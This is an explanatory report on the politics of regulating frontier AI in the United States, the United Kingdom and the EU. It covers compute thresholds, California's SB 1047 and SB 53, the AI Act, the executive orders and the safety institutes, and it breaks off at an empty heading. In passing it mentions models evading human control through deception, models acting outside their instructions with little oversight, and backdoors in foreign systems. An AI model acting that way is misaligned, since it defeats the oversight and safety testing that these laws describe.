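# Frontier AI Regulation in the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, and the Political Obstacles to Binding Rules

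## Frontier models, binding rules and who can make them

Frontier AI regulation is the law and policy that governs the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks. A handful of companies, most of them American, develop these models. The European Union has a law in force that imposes fines for violations. The UK government tests models by agreement with their developers. The US federal government also relies on agreement, while several states have passed their own laws.

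Much of the political argument is about whether rules should be binding. A binding rule is a legal duty, and breaching it carries a penalty or lets an authority intervene. A developer may join or leave a voluntary framework without legal penalty.

### How the law identifies a frontier model

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the limit of current capability. That limit moves every few months, and a company needs to know whether a law will apply to a model before starting an expensive training run. Legislators therefore usually identify frontier models by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train the model, usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). A compute threshold is the amount of training compute above which a rule applies.

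*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the main reasons for using training compute as the measure. Researchers have found that prediction errors shrink as training compute grows, a pattern described by scaling laws, and smaller errors tend to go with greater capability. A developer can estimate compute before training, when there is no model to test. The companies that supply the chips can check the figure without learning the developer's secrets. Compute is also expensive, so few small firms would reach a high threshold.

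Compute is still a crude proxy for capability and a cruder one for risk, according to Heim and Koessler. They would use it only to decide which models deserve a closer look, and would then test those models to determine which safeguards they need. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) likewise argues that compute thresholds should not set the conditions under which a risky activity may go ahead.

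The arithmetic is simple enough to do by hand. The European Commission (2025), the EU's executive body, gives this approximation for large language models in its guidelines on general-purpose AI:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter per token. Two of these run the model forward to make a prediction, and the other four work backward to calculate how each parameter should change.

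Take a model with 100 billion parameters and 20 trillion training tokens:

6 × 10^11 × (2 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP

That is above the EU's threshold of 10^25 and well below the 10^26 that American laws use. Now give the model one trillion parameters and the same data:

6 × 10^12 × (2 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP

This model is above both. The formula holds for "dense" models, which use every parameter for every token. Many large models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, so putting their full parameter count into the formula would overstate the compute.

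The Commission also accepts an estimate based on hardware, which multiplies the number of chips by the running time, each chip's peak speed and the share of that speed the chip achieves in practice. With the Commission's figures for Nvidia's H100 chip (989 trillion operations per second, at 50% utilisation), 10,000 chips would finish training the smaller model in about four weeks and the larger one in about nine months.

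Both examples are close to a threshold, so how compute is estimated and counted matters. The European Commission allows an error margin of 30%, so the true figure for the smaller model could be anywhere from 0.84 to 1.56 × 10^25, on either side of the threshold. Under the Commission's guidelines, a developer that generates its own private training data must count the compute used to generate them, including discarded samples. It may leave out safety testing and the training of a larger "parent" model whose outputs it used to teach a smaller one. Heim and Koessler would have counted only the main training run, because the scaling laws describe that run and later fine-tuning usually added only about 1% to the compute. Developers have since put far more compute into reinforcement learning after the main run, which weakens that argument.

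Crossing a compute threshold has different legal effects in the EU and California. The EU's AI Act places the heaviest duties on systemic-risk models. Article 51 presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is in this category, according to the European Commission's consolidated text of July 2026. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, using criteria that include the size of the data set and the kinds of input and output the model handles, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's copy of the Act. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, leaves less to judgement. It defines a frontier model as a broadly trained, general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations. That count includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, according to *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the text in AGORA,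 a database of AI laws.

### The instruments, from weakest to strongest

A law can impose light or heavy requirements on the developer of a model it covers. Seven instruments recur in the laws and proposals of the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union.

| Instrument | What the developer must do | What the state can do on a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary commitment | Keep a promise, such as giving a government institute early access | Nothing under AI law, though it can publicise the failure |
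| Transparency duty | Publish its safety policy and a summary of its risk assessments | Fine it for missing or misleading documents |
| Incident reporting | Tell an authority, by a deadline, when an AI system has caused or nearly caused serious harm | Fine it for silence or delay |
| Third-party audit | Let an independent body check whether it did what the law or its own policy requires | Fine it for refusing, and use the findings to pursue other breaches |
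| Mandatory pre-release testing | Submit the model to a government or outside tester before release | Penalise a release without the test |
| Licensing | Wait for an authority's approval before training or release | Refuse or withdraw the licence, and punish anyone who proceeds without one |
| Power to halt | Stop training or withdraw a model when an authority orders it | Impose daily fines or, in some proposals, bring criminal charges |

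The first row covers an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. According to a legal summary on Mondaq, it lets developers give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release to trusted partners. The order expressly does not authorize any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", and developers can decline to take part without breaking any law.

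SB 53 combines transparency with incident reporting. A large developer, meaning one with annual revenue above $500 million, must publish a framework that describes how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, as well as a report with each new frontier model. Only California's Attorney General can enforce the law, seeking up to $1 million per violation, including when a large developer fails to follow its own framework. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes the act as an attempt to turn years of voluntary corporate commitments into something the state can enforce. However, companies still write those commitments themselves, so a company that promises less has fewer commitments it can be penalized for breaking.

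California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days from discovery to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. In AGORA's copy of the law, the theft of a model's weights (its trained parameters) counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. The EU's AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, however, treats a serious security breach as reportable in itself. SB 53's penalty clause names only large developers, so a smaller firm above the compute threshold must report incidents but faces no fine under that clause.

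SB 53 requires a large developer to describe how it uses outside evaluators and to disclose how far they took part. A developer that used none could apparently comply by saying so, whereas an audit duty would require an outside check. Mandatory testing goes further because it can delay a release, but unless the law attaches a consequence to a bad result, the developer can hand over the model, wait out the testing period and release it anyway. A licensing requirement would prevent this by barring release until a regulator approves the model, as is already the case for the sale of new medicines.

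Unlike licensing, which requires a developer to get approval first, a power to halt lets the developer proceed unless an authority orders it to stop. The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the US Congress, would create such a power for imminent catastrophic risks. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026), the developer could demand a quick hearing at which the government would have to justify its order, and then go to court. Defying an order would carry penalties of up to $10 million per violation per day, and wilful defiance would be a crime.

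The ranking at this end of the table is therefore debatable. Licensing burdens every release, whereas a halt order affects few models but can force a product already on sale off the market. Neither a withdrawn licence nor a halt order can do much about an open-weight model, one whose developer has published its parameters, because nobody can recall the copies.

### The United States: Congress, the president and the states

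Congress can bind AI companies across the whole country by passing a statute. A president acting alone has much less power. An executive order instructs federal agencies on how to use powers they already hold, and it can bind a company only where the Constitution or an earlier statute supplies the authority. In October 2023, for example, an executive order required developers to notify the government of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The White House based that duty on the Defense Production Act of 1950. A later president can cancel an executive order by signing a new one.

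The same limit applies when a president wants to remove rules. In December 2025 Trump signed an order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold federal broadband money from some states. The Brennan Center's *Trump's AI Order Is More Bark than Bite* (2025) argues that neither the Constitution nor Congress has given the president power to displace state AI rules by executive order. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Executive Order Tries to Thwart "Onerous" AI State Regulation*, adds that the order lacks the force of law and that state laws will probably stay in effect even while the federal government sues. Federal agencies may lack the power to displace state rules too. Sehgal (2026), in *POTUS Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence*, a presentation to Vermont legislators, noted that Congress has given the Federal Communications Commission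 no clear authority over AI development.

States can legislate without federal permission because they hold a general power to protect health, safety and welfare. Their laws can cover companies that do business in the state, even if they are based elsewhere. Because frontier developers sell nationwide, one large state's law can change how they behave across the country.

Congress can take that power away through preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, because the Constitution's Supremacy Clause makes federal law supreme. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2023) distinguishes two kinds. Preemption is express when a federal statute states which state laws it displaces. It is implied when the displacement follows from the statute's structure and purpose, because federal rules already fill the whole field, because a company cannot obey both laws at once,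 or because the state law obstructs what Congress set out to do. In every case, courts ask what Congress intended. They sometimes start by presuming that Congress meant to leave state law alone, but the Supreme Court has applied that presumption unevenly.

A statute can also contain savings clauses, which protect named kinds of state law. These clauses create the distinction between ceiling and floor preemption, which is central to the American debate. Ordinary preemption, in the form its critics call a ceiling, removes state rules on a subject whether they are weaker or stricter than the federal rule. Floor preemption, as Duke University (2022) defines it, combines express preemption with a savings clause for stricter state laws.

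Suppose Congress required developers to report serious incidents within three days, while one state allowed 15 days and another allowed one. A federal ceiling would override both state deadlines, while a federal floor would override only the 15-day deadline.

In June 2026, Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that a draft federal bill would turn the existing floor into "a federal ceiling", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Supporters of broad preemption reply that a company operating in fifty states needs one set of rules, and that federal agencies have more expertise.

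Floors are harder to apply than the example suggests. Two deadlines are easy to compare, but it is much less clear whether a state law with more audits and lower fines is stricter than a federal law with fewer audits and higher fines. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) raises this problem about the floor that Trahan, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, proposed in November 2026, because someone would have to decide which state laws count as more protective.

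### The United Kingdom: government bills

The UK has no such contest between two levels of government over frontier AI. Parliament can make any law, and the government normally has a majority in the House of Commons and controls most of its timetable. A binding rule on frontier models would therefore almost certainly begin as a government bill. Ministers draft the text, both Houses debate and amend it, and it becomes law when the King gives his assent. Individual members can also introduce bills, but few pass without ministers' support.

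The King opens each parliamentary session by reading a speech, written by ministers, that lists the laws they plan to propose. The King's Speech signals priorities but has no legal effect, so ministers can drop a bill they announced in it or introduce one they left out.

Select committees, cross-party groups of parliamentarians who examine an area of policy, can question ministers and company executives and publish recommendations. By convention the government responds to a Commons committee within about two months, but it can reject the recommendations. The AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests frontier models, has no statutory power to demand a model, so it can test only what developers agree to share.

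### The European Union: one regulation, one enforcer

The European Commission proposes EU laws, and the European Parliament and the Council, made up of ministers from the member states, must both approve them. The AI Act is a regulation, so it applies directly in every member state, whereas each country has to write a directive into its national law. The Act also applies to developers outside the EU, including those in California, if they put their models on the European market.

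National authorities enforce much of the AI Act, but the Commission enforces the rules for general-purpose models through the AI Office. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, evaluate a model itself, call for safeguards or a recall, and impose fines. The Commission's guidelines put the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million, compared with $1 million per violation under SB 53.

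The Commission can also change the compute threshold without a new law. Article 51 lets it adopt a delegated act, which takes effect unless the Parliament or the Council objects. California's Department of Technology reviews the definition of a frontier model every year but can only recommend that the legislature change it.

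## 2023 and 2024: a shared start on safety, and the first splits

In late 2023 the American, British and European authorities described the danger from frontier models in much the same terms. The United States, which later became the main opponent of binding rules, acted first. On 30 October President Biden ordered developers to report to the government on their largest models. On 1 and 2 November representatives of all three authorities met at Bletchley Park in England and agreed that such models could cause catastrophic harm. In December EU negotiators agreed the rules for these models that are now in the AI Act.

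### Biden's reporting duty

Executive Order 14110 gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from companies that were developing "dual-use foundation models" or intended to (Federal Register, 2023). The term covered models that perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, such as helping non-experts make biological or chemical weapons, automatically finding and exploiting software flaws, or evading human control through deception. A model could meet the definition even if its developer had added safeguards.

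Companies had to describe their training plans, who held the model's weights, and how they protected the training and the weights from attack. They also had to hand over the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do harm. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, was to write guidance for those tests. Until then, companies had to report any testing they had already done on matters such as biological weapons, software vulnerabilities and self-replication. The reporting section did not require companies to run any particular test or block the release of a model that did badly.

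Until the Commerce Department set its own technical definition, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23. Owners of large computing clusters also had to report if the cluster could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second. A cluster that size, running at its theoretical peak, would reach the general threshold in just under 12 days and the biological one in about 17 minutes.

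Biden brought the reporting duty under the Defense Production Act by tying it to the "continuous availability" of safe and reliable AI for national defence and critical infrastructure. He used emergency economic powers, which earlier presidents had invoked against cyberattacks, for a separate plan to make American cloud companies report foreign customers who trained large models.

Using powers from older statutes was quick, but it made the duty depend on one president's instruction to one cabinet secretary. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*). He then ordered a review of everything agencies had done under it (Federal Register, 2025). The Defense Production Act itself remained in force, so a later president could try to use it the same way again.

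### What governments agreed at Bletchley

Twenty-eight countries, including China, and the EU endorsed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023). The signatories said the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". They named misuse and loss of control as the likely causes, and were most worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology.

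The signatories agreed only to study the risks together and build "respective risk-based policies", which could differ with national circumstances and legal systems. They also recognised the importance of a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach. A government could therefore keep its word whether or not it legislated. The declaration never acquired legal force, though New Zealand also joined in October 2024.

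On the second day a smaller group discussed testing. It consisted of ten countries, the EU and companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, xAI and France's Mistral. China is not listed as a participant. According to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the participants agreed that the risks of new models needed rigorous assessment before and after deployment. Governments recognised that they had a growing role in ensuring external evaluation of frontier models developed in their countries, and they planned to share results where it was safe. Because most frontier developers were American, much of that work would fall to the US government.

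The testing statement set no deadline for handing over a model and no consequence if a model tested badly. Alongside it, the UK launched its AI Safety Institute, whose first task was to have an evaluation process ready for the models due in 2024. In a statement to the UK Parliament, ministers called the institute the first such body in the world. They also announced a scientific report on frontier AI led by Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern machine learning.

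In the same week, the Biden administration announced an American AI Safety Institute, housed in NIST. Neither institute could compel a developer to submit a model. Both continued after the governments that founded them left office, but under new names. The British one became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) later that year.

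Britain and the EU were already taking different approaches. The UK's Conservative government had developed the ability to test models but had not decided whether to legislate, and Labour promised a law only in 2024. The EU was already considering a bill and had to decide whether it should cover frontier models.

### How general-purpose models entered the AI Act

When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, it meant to regulate how AI was used. The draft banned a few applications, put strict duties on "high-risk" ones, such as those affecting safety or fundamental rights, and left most others nearly unregulated. The Commission expected no more than 5% to 15% of applications to count as high-risk. A company that supplied a model for someone else's high-risk system had to do little more than cooperate.

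*Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, an early legal analysis of the deal, traces how that design came under strain in the Council, where member states take turns to preside. Slovenia's presidency explicitly excluded general-purpose AI, and France's then brought it back for high-risk uses. The Council settled its position on 6 December 2022, days after OpenAI launched ChatGPT. The paper notes that under this position, a developer could avoid the duties by excluding high-risk uses in its terms of use.

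The European Parliament moved more slowly, so it had time to react to ChatGPT. In June 2023 it voted to place duties on the developers of foundation models, the large models that others use to build applications. These developers would have to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights and democracy, with help from independent experts. Spain, which held the Council presidency in the second half of 2023, then worked on a compromise with heavier duties for the most capable models.

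On 18 November, sixteen days after Bletchley, France, Germany and Italy tried to stop this. All three had endorsed the declaration and joined the testing session. Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI* called their move a U-turn. Mistral and the German developer Aleph Alpha had pressed for lighter rules, and the governments wanted European companies to be able to compete.

*An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023), a paper by Italy, France and Germany, argued that the risk lay in applications "rather than in the technology itself". It opposed "un-tested norms" for foundation models and any two-tier system, and proposed "mandatory self-regulation" under a code of conduct instead. Each developer would have to publish a model card, a document describing the model's capabilities, limits and test results, but would face no sanctions at first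 for failing to do so. Sanctions could follow only after an observation period and a further impact assessment, and only if developers repeatedly broke the code without correcting the breach.

The final negotiations began on 6 December and took more than 37 hours. Negotiators dealt with foundation models in the first 22 hours. Agence Europe judged that Parliament's approach "seems to have prevailed". Every developer of a general-purpose model would have to document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. Developers of systemic-risk models would also have to evaluate them, run adversarial tests, reduce the risks they found, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. Open-source models were exempt from most of these duties unless they posed a systemic risk. France, Germany and Italy had wanted codes instead of legal duties, and the deal kept codes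 as a way for developers to show that they complied with the duties.

Negotiators considered compute thresholds from 10^21 to 10^26 FLOP and chose 10^25, ten times stricter than Biden's figure. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* questions this choice because it was unclear how the number related to danger. Researchers had suggested 10^26 in July 2023 as an example of a simple test for dangerous capabilities. The paper also predicts that any fixed threshold will become outdated, since smaller models with better training data were already outperforming larger ones. Negotiators partly allowed for this by letting the Commission change the threshold and letting developers argue that a model above it posed no systemic risk.

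France and Germany kept pushing for looser rules into January. Member states still approved the deal on 2 February 2024, as Agence Europe's *AI Act, Member States give green light to political agreement* reported. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties for general-purpose models took effect a year later.

The most visible resistance to binding European rules in this period came from three of the EU's largest member states while the White House was introducing its own reporting requirement, so American pressure under Trump cannot explain that resistance.

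### California's SB 1047

California's legislature tried to go well beyond reporting requirements. Senate Bill 1047, written by State Senator Scott Wiener, would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered a new model if its training used more than 10^26 operations and that compute cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. A company that fine-tuned a covered model became responsible for the result as a developer if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million.

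Because of the cost condition, whether the bill covered a model could depend on the price of computing. On the Commission's figures for Nvidia's H100 chip, 10^26 operations take about 56 million chip-hours. At an assumed rent of $2 an hour, that would cost $112 million and the bill would apply, but at $1.50 it would cost $84 million and fall below the $100 million threshold. From 2027 a state agency could have reset the compute figures every year, but it could have adjusted the $100 million only for inflation. Cheaper computing would therefore have taken models of a given size out of the bill's scope. In *Guide to SB 1047*, Zvi Mowshowitz, a supporter of the bill who blogs as thezvi, stressed the cost condition to reassure small developers that almost none of the bill would apply to them below $100 million.

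The bill addressed "critical harm", which it defined as mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure; or harm on that scale from a model that, with little human oversight, did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. The definition also included other harms of comparable gravity, but excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

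| Stage | What a developer would have had to do |
|---|---|
| Before training | Protect the model from theft and misuse; be able to shut down promptly the training run and every copy under its control; publish a safety protocol, with limited redactions, that described its tests and when it would order a shutdown |
| Before release | Assess whether the model could cause critical harm; keep test records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests; take reasonable care to put safeguards in place |
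| After release | Report safety incidents to the Attorney General within 72 hours; hire an independent auditor every year from 2026; file an annual compliance statement signed by a senior executive |

Cloud operators would have had to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model. The bill would also have protected employees who told the state about dangers.

The developer would decide for itself whether the risk was unreasonable, without needing a license, and the Attorney General could challenge that decision in court. If a violation caused death, injury or property damage, or created an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10% of the cost of the training compute, and 30% for a repeat violation. For a model with $100 million of training compute, that meant up to $10 million for the first violation and $30 million for a repeat. The Attorney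 General could also ask for damages or a court order.

Open-weight developers had a particular reason to worry about the duty of care, which extended to copies they did not control, including some that other people had modified. A developer might have had to defend its decision to publish a model because of what someone else later did with the weights. The shutdown duty covered only copies that the developer controlled, so it would not have required anyone to recall a published model.

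Wiener softened the bill in August 2024. THE Journal's *California AI Regulation Bill Moves to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024) reported that he had removed criminal penalties for perjury and dropped a proposed regulator, the Frontier Model Division. The final text instead proposed a nine-member Board of Frontier Models, which would have to approve the state agency's new compute thresholds. Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group, presented the amended bill as light-touch legislation in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*.

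Opposition continued after the amendments. *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* (Brice, 2024) reported that the tech industry lobbied intensely against the bill, partly because it would have become a de facto national standard while Congress did nothing. OpenAI also opposed it (Gluck, 2024, *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*). The dispute crossed party lines. Elon Musk, who owned a frontier developer, supported the bill, while Nancy Pelosi, the former Democratic Speaker of the US House, criticized it (JURIST, 2024, *California governor vetoes AI regulation bill for over-breadth*). The State Assembly passed the bill by 49 votes to 15.

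Governor Gavin Newsom, also a Democrat, vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he wrote that California "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" and that a state law might well be justified if Congress failed to act, but he rejected the bill's way of choosing what to regulate. He argued that smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as the large ones, so a law aimed only at the most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security. The bill also took no account of whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data.

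SB 1047 never became law. The following year California enacted SB 53, which kept the requirements to publish safety frameworks and report incidents but dropped the mandatory audit and the ban on releasing unreasonably risky models.

### Regulating models or their uses

Newsom vetoed the California bill on grounds close to those France, Germany and Italy had raised ten months earlier against EU rules for foundation models. The EU adopted rules despite their objection, which has remained the standard argument against frontier model laws.

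The case for regulating uses starts from the fact that one model can do very different jobs, such as helping a tourist write a postcard and helping a hospital decide which patients to treat first. Only the second use can kill someone, and the hospital knows far more about its patients and procedures than the model's developer does. A rule for hospitals would also apply whether the model was large or small, so it would not go out of date as training methods improved. Developers would not have to answer for every way a customer might use a general tool.

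Regulating use works well for organisations that use AI openly, but badly for the harms that SB 1047 was written to prevent. Someone planning a biological attack will not register a high-risk use, and the attack is already a crime, so another rule on use would do little to prevent it. If thieves steal a model's weights, or the model acts outside its instructions, there may be no lawful user for a regulator to supervise. Mowshowitz argued in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that once a developer has built an unsafe system, restrictions on what people may do with it come "with no way to enforce that on users". The loophole in the Council's 2022 text was a milder version of the same problem, because a developer could write a prohibition into its terms and leave the model unchanged.

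Regulating the model puts the duty on the company that can alter it. A hospital that buys access to a model usually cannot retrain it, inspect its training data or secure its weights. There are also few frontier developers and many users, so a regulator has fewer companies to watch. Finally, one correction by the developer benefits everyone who builds on the model. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* used this point to defend the EU deal.

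It is hard to decide which models to cover and what to require of them. Newsom was right that a compute threshold can miss a dangerous specialised model, which is a reason to add a second test. Biden's order had one, a lower threshold for biological models, but SB 1047 had nothing comparable. Newsom's complaint that the bill burdened "even the most basic functions" is weaker. The duties applied to the model as a whole, so a developer would not have needed a new assessment each time a customer used it to summarise an email.

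SB 1047's standard of care was a harder problem. Before releasing a general-purpose model, a developer would have had to judge what risks it would pose after other people modified it or connected it to other software. The bill required developers to consider industry best practice and guidance from NIST and the American AI Safety Institute, but the institute was still writing its guidance when Newsom vetoed the bill. In early cases, courts would have had to decide what counted as reasonable testing with few settled methods to guide them. Supporters could answer that courts apply the same standard to other new technologies, but that would have done little to reassure a developer deciding whether to release a model.

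Governments can regulate both specific uses of AI and the most capable models, as the AI Act does with its rules for high-risk uses and systemic-risk models. Newsom wrote that he had signed more than a dozen bills on specific AI risks in the 30 days before he vetoed SB 1047. In September 2025 he also signed SB 53, which identifies frontier models by the same threshold of 10^26 operations, regardless of how they are used. He accepted that threshold once the duties were lighter, so SB 1047's heavier duties probably mattered at least as much to him as its focus on large models.

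## 2025: the US government rejects safety regulation

Donald Trump returned to office less than four months after Newsom's veto. In his first year back, American officials opposed safety regulation at home and abroad. They argued that catastrophic risk was speculative, that safety rules benefited the largest companies, that regulation would let China take the lead, and that talk of risk was a cover for censorship or ideology. Officials often made several of these claims in the same speech, but each needs its own evidence. The administration did keep much of its predecessor's work on testing frontier models.

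### The January orders

Trump revoked Biden's AI order on 20 January 2025 as the 59th item on a list of 78 orders and actions. In the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), he justified the list as a whole by attacking diversity programmes, border policy and climate regulation, but gave no reason specific to AI.

On 23 January 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14179. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), makes it American policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" and calls for AI systems free from "ideological bias or engineered social agendas". The word "safe" appears in it only where it cites the title of Biden's order.

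Trump's order required agencies to suspend, revise or rescind, as far as the law allowed, anything they had done under Biden's order that obstructed the new policy. Until they finished, they had to grant every available exemption. The White House budget office had 60 days to rewrite two memoranda on how agencies use and buy AI, and Trump's advisers had 180 days to write an action plan. Trump's order did not replace Biden's reporting duty, so developers no longer had to tell the federal government about their largest training runs.

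### Vance's speech in Paris

On 11 February Vice President JD Vance opened his speech to the AI Action Summit in Paris, a successor to the Bletchley meeting, by saying, "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety," according to The Spectator's *JD Vance's full speech on AI and the EU*. He said he had come to talk about opportunity and that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future.

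Vance used part of the speech to warn Europe that he would not accept foreign governments tightening their rules on American technology companies, according to lmmx's *Transcript of JD Vance remarks at Paris AI Summit* (2025), a lightly edited text on GitHub. He complained about two EU laws, the Digital Services Act, which covers online content, and the GDPR, which covers personal data. He did not mention the AI Act, whose duties for general-purpose models would take effect six months later.

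Vance also promised to protect American AI and chips from theft and misuse, and near the end he acknowledged that safety concerns would not all disappear. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had left OpenAI, noticed this at the time in *Emergency blog post*. He thought Vance might accept light rules aimed at the most extreme risks, though he admitted that Vance had not said so directly. *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, welcomed the speech as a rejection of European-style precaution.

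### The declaration the US and the UK did not sign

The summit ended with a declaration that had 60 signatories, including China, according to the Law Gazette. The declaration committed governments to an "open", "inclusive" and "ethical" approach to AI. The United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign.

The American government did not give its reasons. LBC's *UK appears not to have signed leaders' declaration at AI summit* (2025) carried reports that the US had raised concerns about the wording, which reportedly included references to "sustainable and inclusive AI".

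The British government said it agreed with much of the declaration but did not sign because the text contained too little "practical clarity on global governance" and too little on the harder questions of national security, according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. Baroness Twycross (2025), a minister, gave the same explanation five months later in a letter to another member of the House of Lords.

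Downing Street denied that Britain had followed Washington in refusing to sign the declaration. "This isn't about the US," a spokesperson said, according to BusinessCloud. The official explanation was thin, and Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, told the BBC that it was hard to find anything in the declaration that the government disagreed with. But Britain said it wanted more attention to security, while the United States reportedly objected to the language of sustainability and inclusion. Britain also signed a separate summit agreement on sustainability, which would have been an odd choice for a government copying the American position. *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, suggested that the refusal could even show willingness to defend the Bletchley agenda. Ministers may still have welcomed the chance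 to avoid a quarrel with Washington.

### From safety institute to CAISI

On 3 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It stayed inside NIST and kept its central job. The US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* instructed CAISI to make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that might threaten national security. CAISI was to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It would also examine foreign systems for backdoors, hidden features that let an outsider take control or extract data.

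Another of CAISI's tasks was to represent the United States abroad and "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". This could conflict with its testing work, because evidence of a dangerous capability in an American model would strengthen the case for the foreign rules CAISI was supposed to resist.

Observers disagreed about how much had changed. Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute about priorities, not semantics*, saw a shift from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and competitiveness. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, written for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, described the same core mission under a new name, with support from both parties. The list of tasks supports MacKenzie on testing, but the priorities around that testing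 had changed, as Carvao argued.

### What the AI Action Plan kept

The White House published its AI Action Plan on 23 July, calling AI "far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage" (AGORA, *2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025). Agencies were to look for federal rules that held back AI and revise or repeal them. They were also to consider a state's AI laws when awarding funding, and to limit the funding if those laws might make it less effective. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, was to review investigations it had opened under Biden in case they burdened AI companies.

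The AI Action Plan left room for states to pass "prudent laws that are not unduly restrictive to innovation". Trump's executive order of December 2025 was more aggressive, creating a task force to challenge state laws in court.

Much of the plan concerned the dangers of AI. The White House acknowledged that the most powerful systems "may pose novel national security risks in the near future", including cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. It thought any risks in American models were likely to indicate what foreign adversaries would soon have, because American companies led the field. It also acknowledged that developers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output. It treated this mainly as an obstacle to using AI in defence and other work where lives are at stake, and wanted to fund research to remove it.

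| Subject | What the White House proposed | Who would have to act |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | CAISI tests frontier models for weapons and cyber risks, in partnership with developers | Developers that agree to take part |
| Understanding and controlling models | The Pentagon's research agency DARPA leads work on interpretability (explaining how a model reaches its outputs), control and resistance to attack | Government agencies and the researchers they fund |
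| Incidents | Homeland Security leads a centre for sharing threat information, and federal response playbooks cover AI | Mainly federal agencies |
| Biological weapons | Laboratories order synthetic DNA and RNA only from suppliers that screen sequences and customers | Institutions that receive federal research money |
| Advanced chips | Officials enforce export controls more strictly and explore ways to verify where chips are | Companies that make or sell chips |

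None of these proposals imposed a binding safety duty on companies for training a frontier model. In *National Security and the AI Action Plan*, the law firm Steptoe found mostly guidance, standards and voluntary evaluations, though it expected some new national-security regulation to follow.

In its biological proposal, the White House wanted enforcement "rather than relying on voluntary attestation", so it did not object to binding safety rules in principle. A supplier can check a DNA order against known pathogens, whereas there was no settled test for whether a frontier model was safe. That difference might explain why the government would hesitate to block a model's release, but it could still have required developers to disclose the tests they already ran without first deciding which tests were best.

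In *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan*, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, praised the plan's proposals on testing and interpretability. It also wanted the government to make developers report publicly on their safety tests and their models' capabilities.

The plan's section on evaluating frontier models also did not list a model evading human control among the risks that CAISI should test for, although Biden's order had covered that danger. The White House did propose research on AI control.

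### Speculative risk

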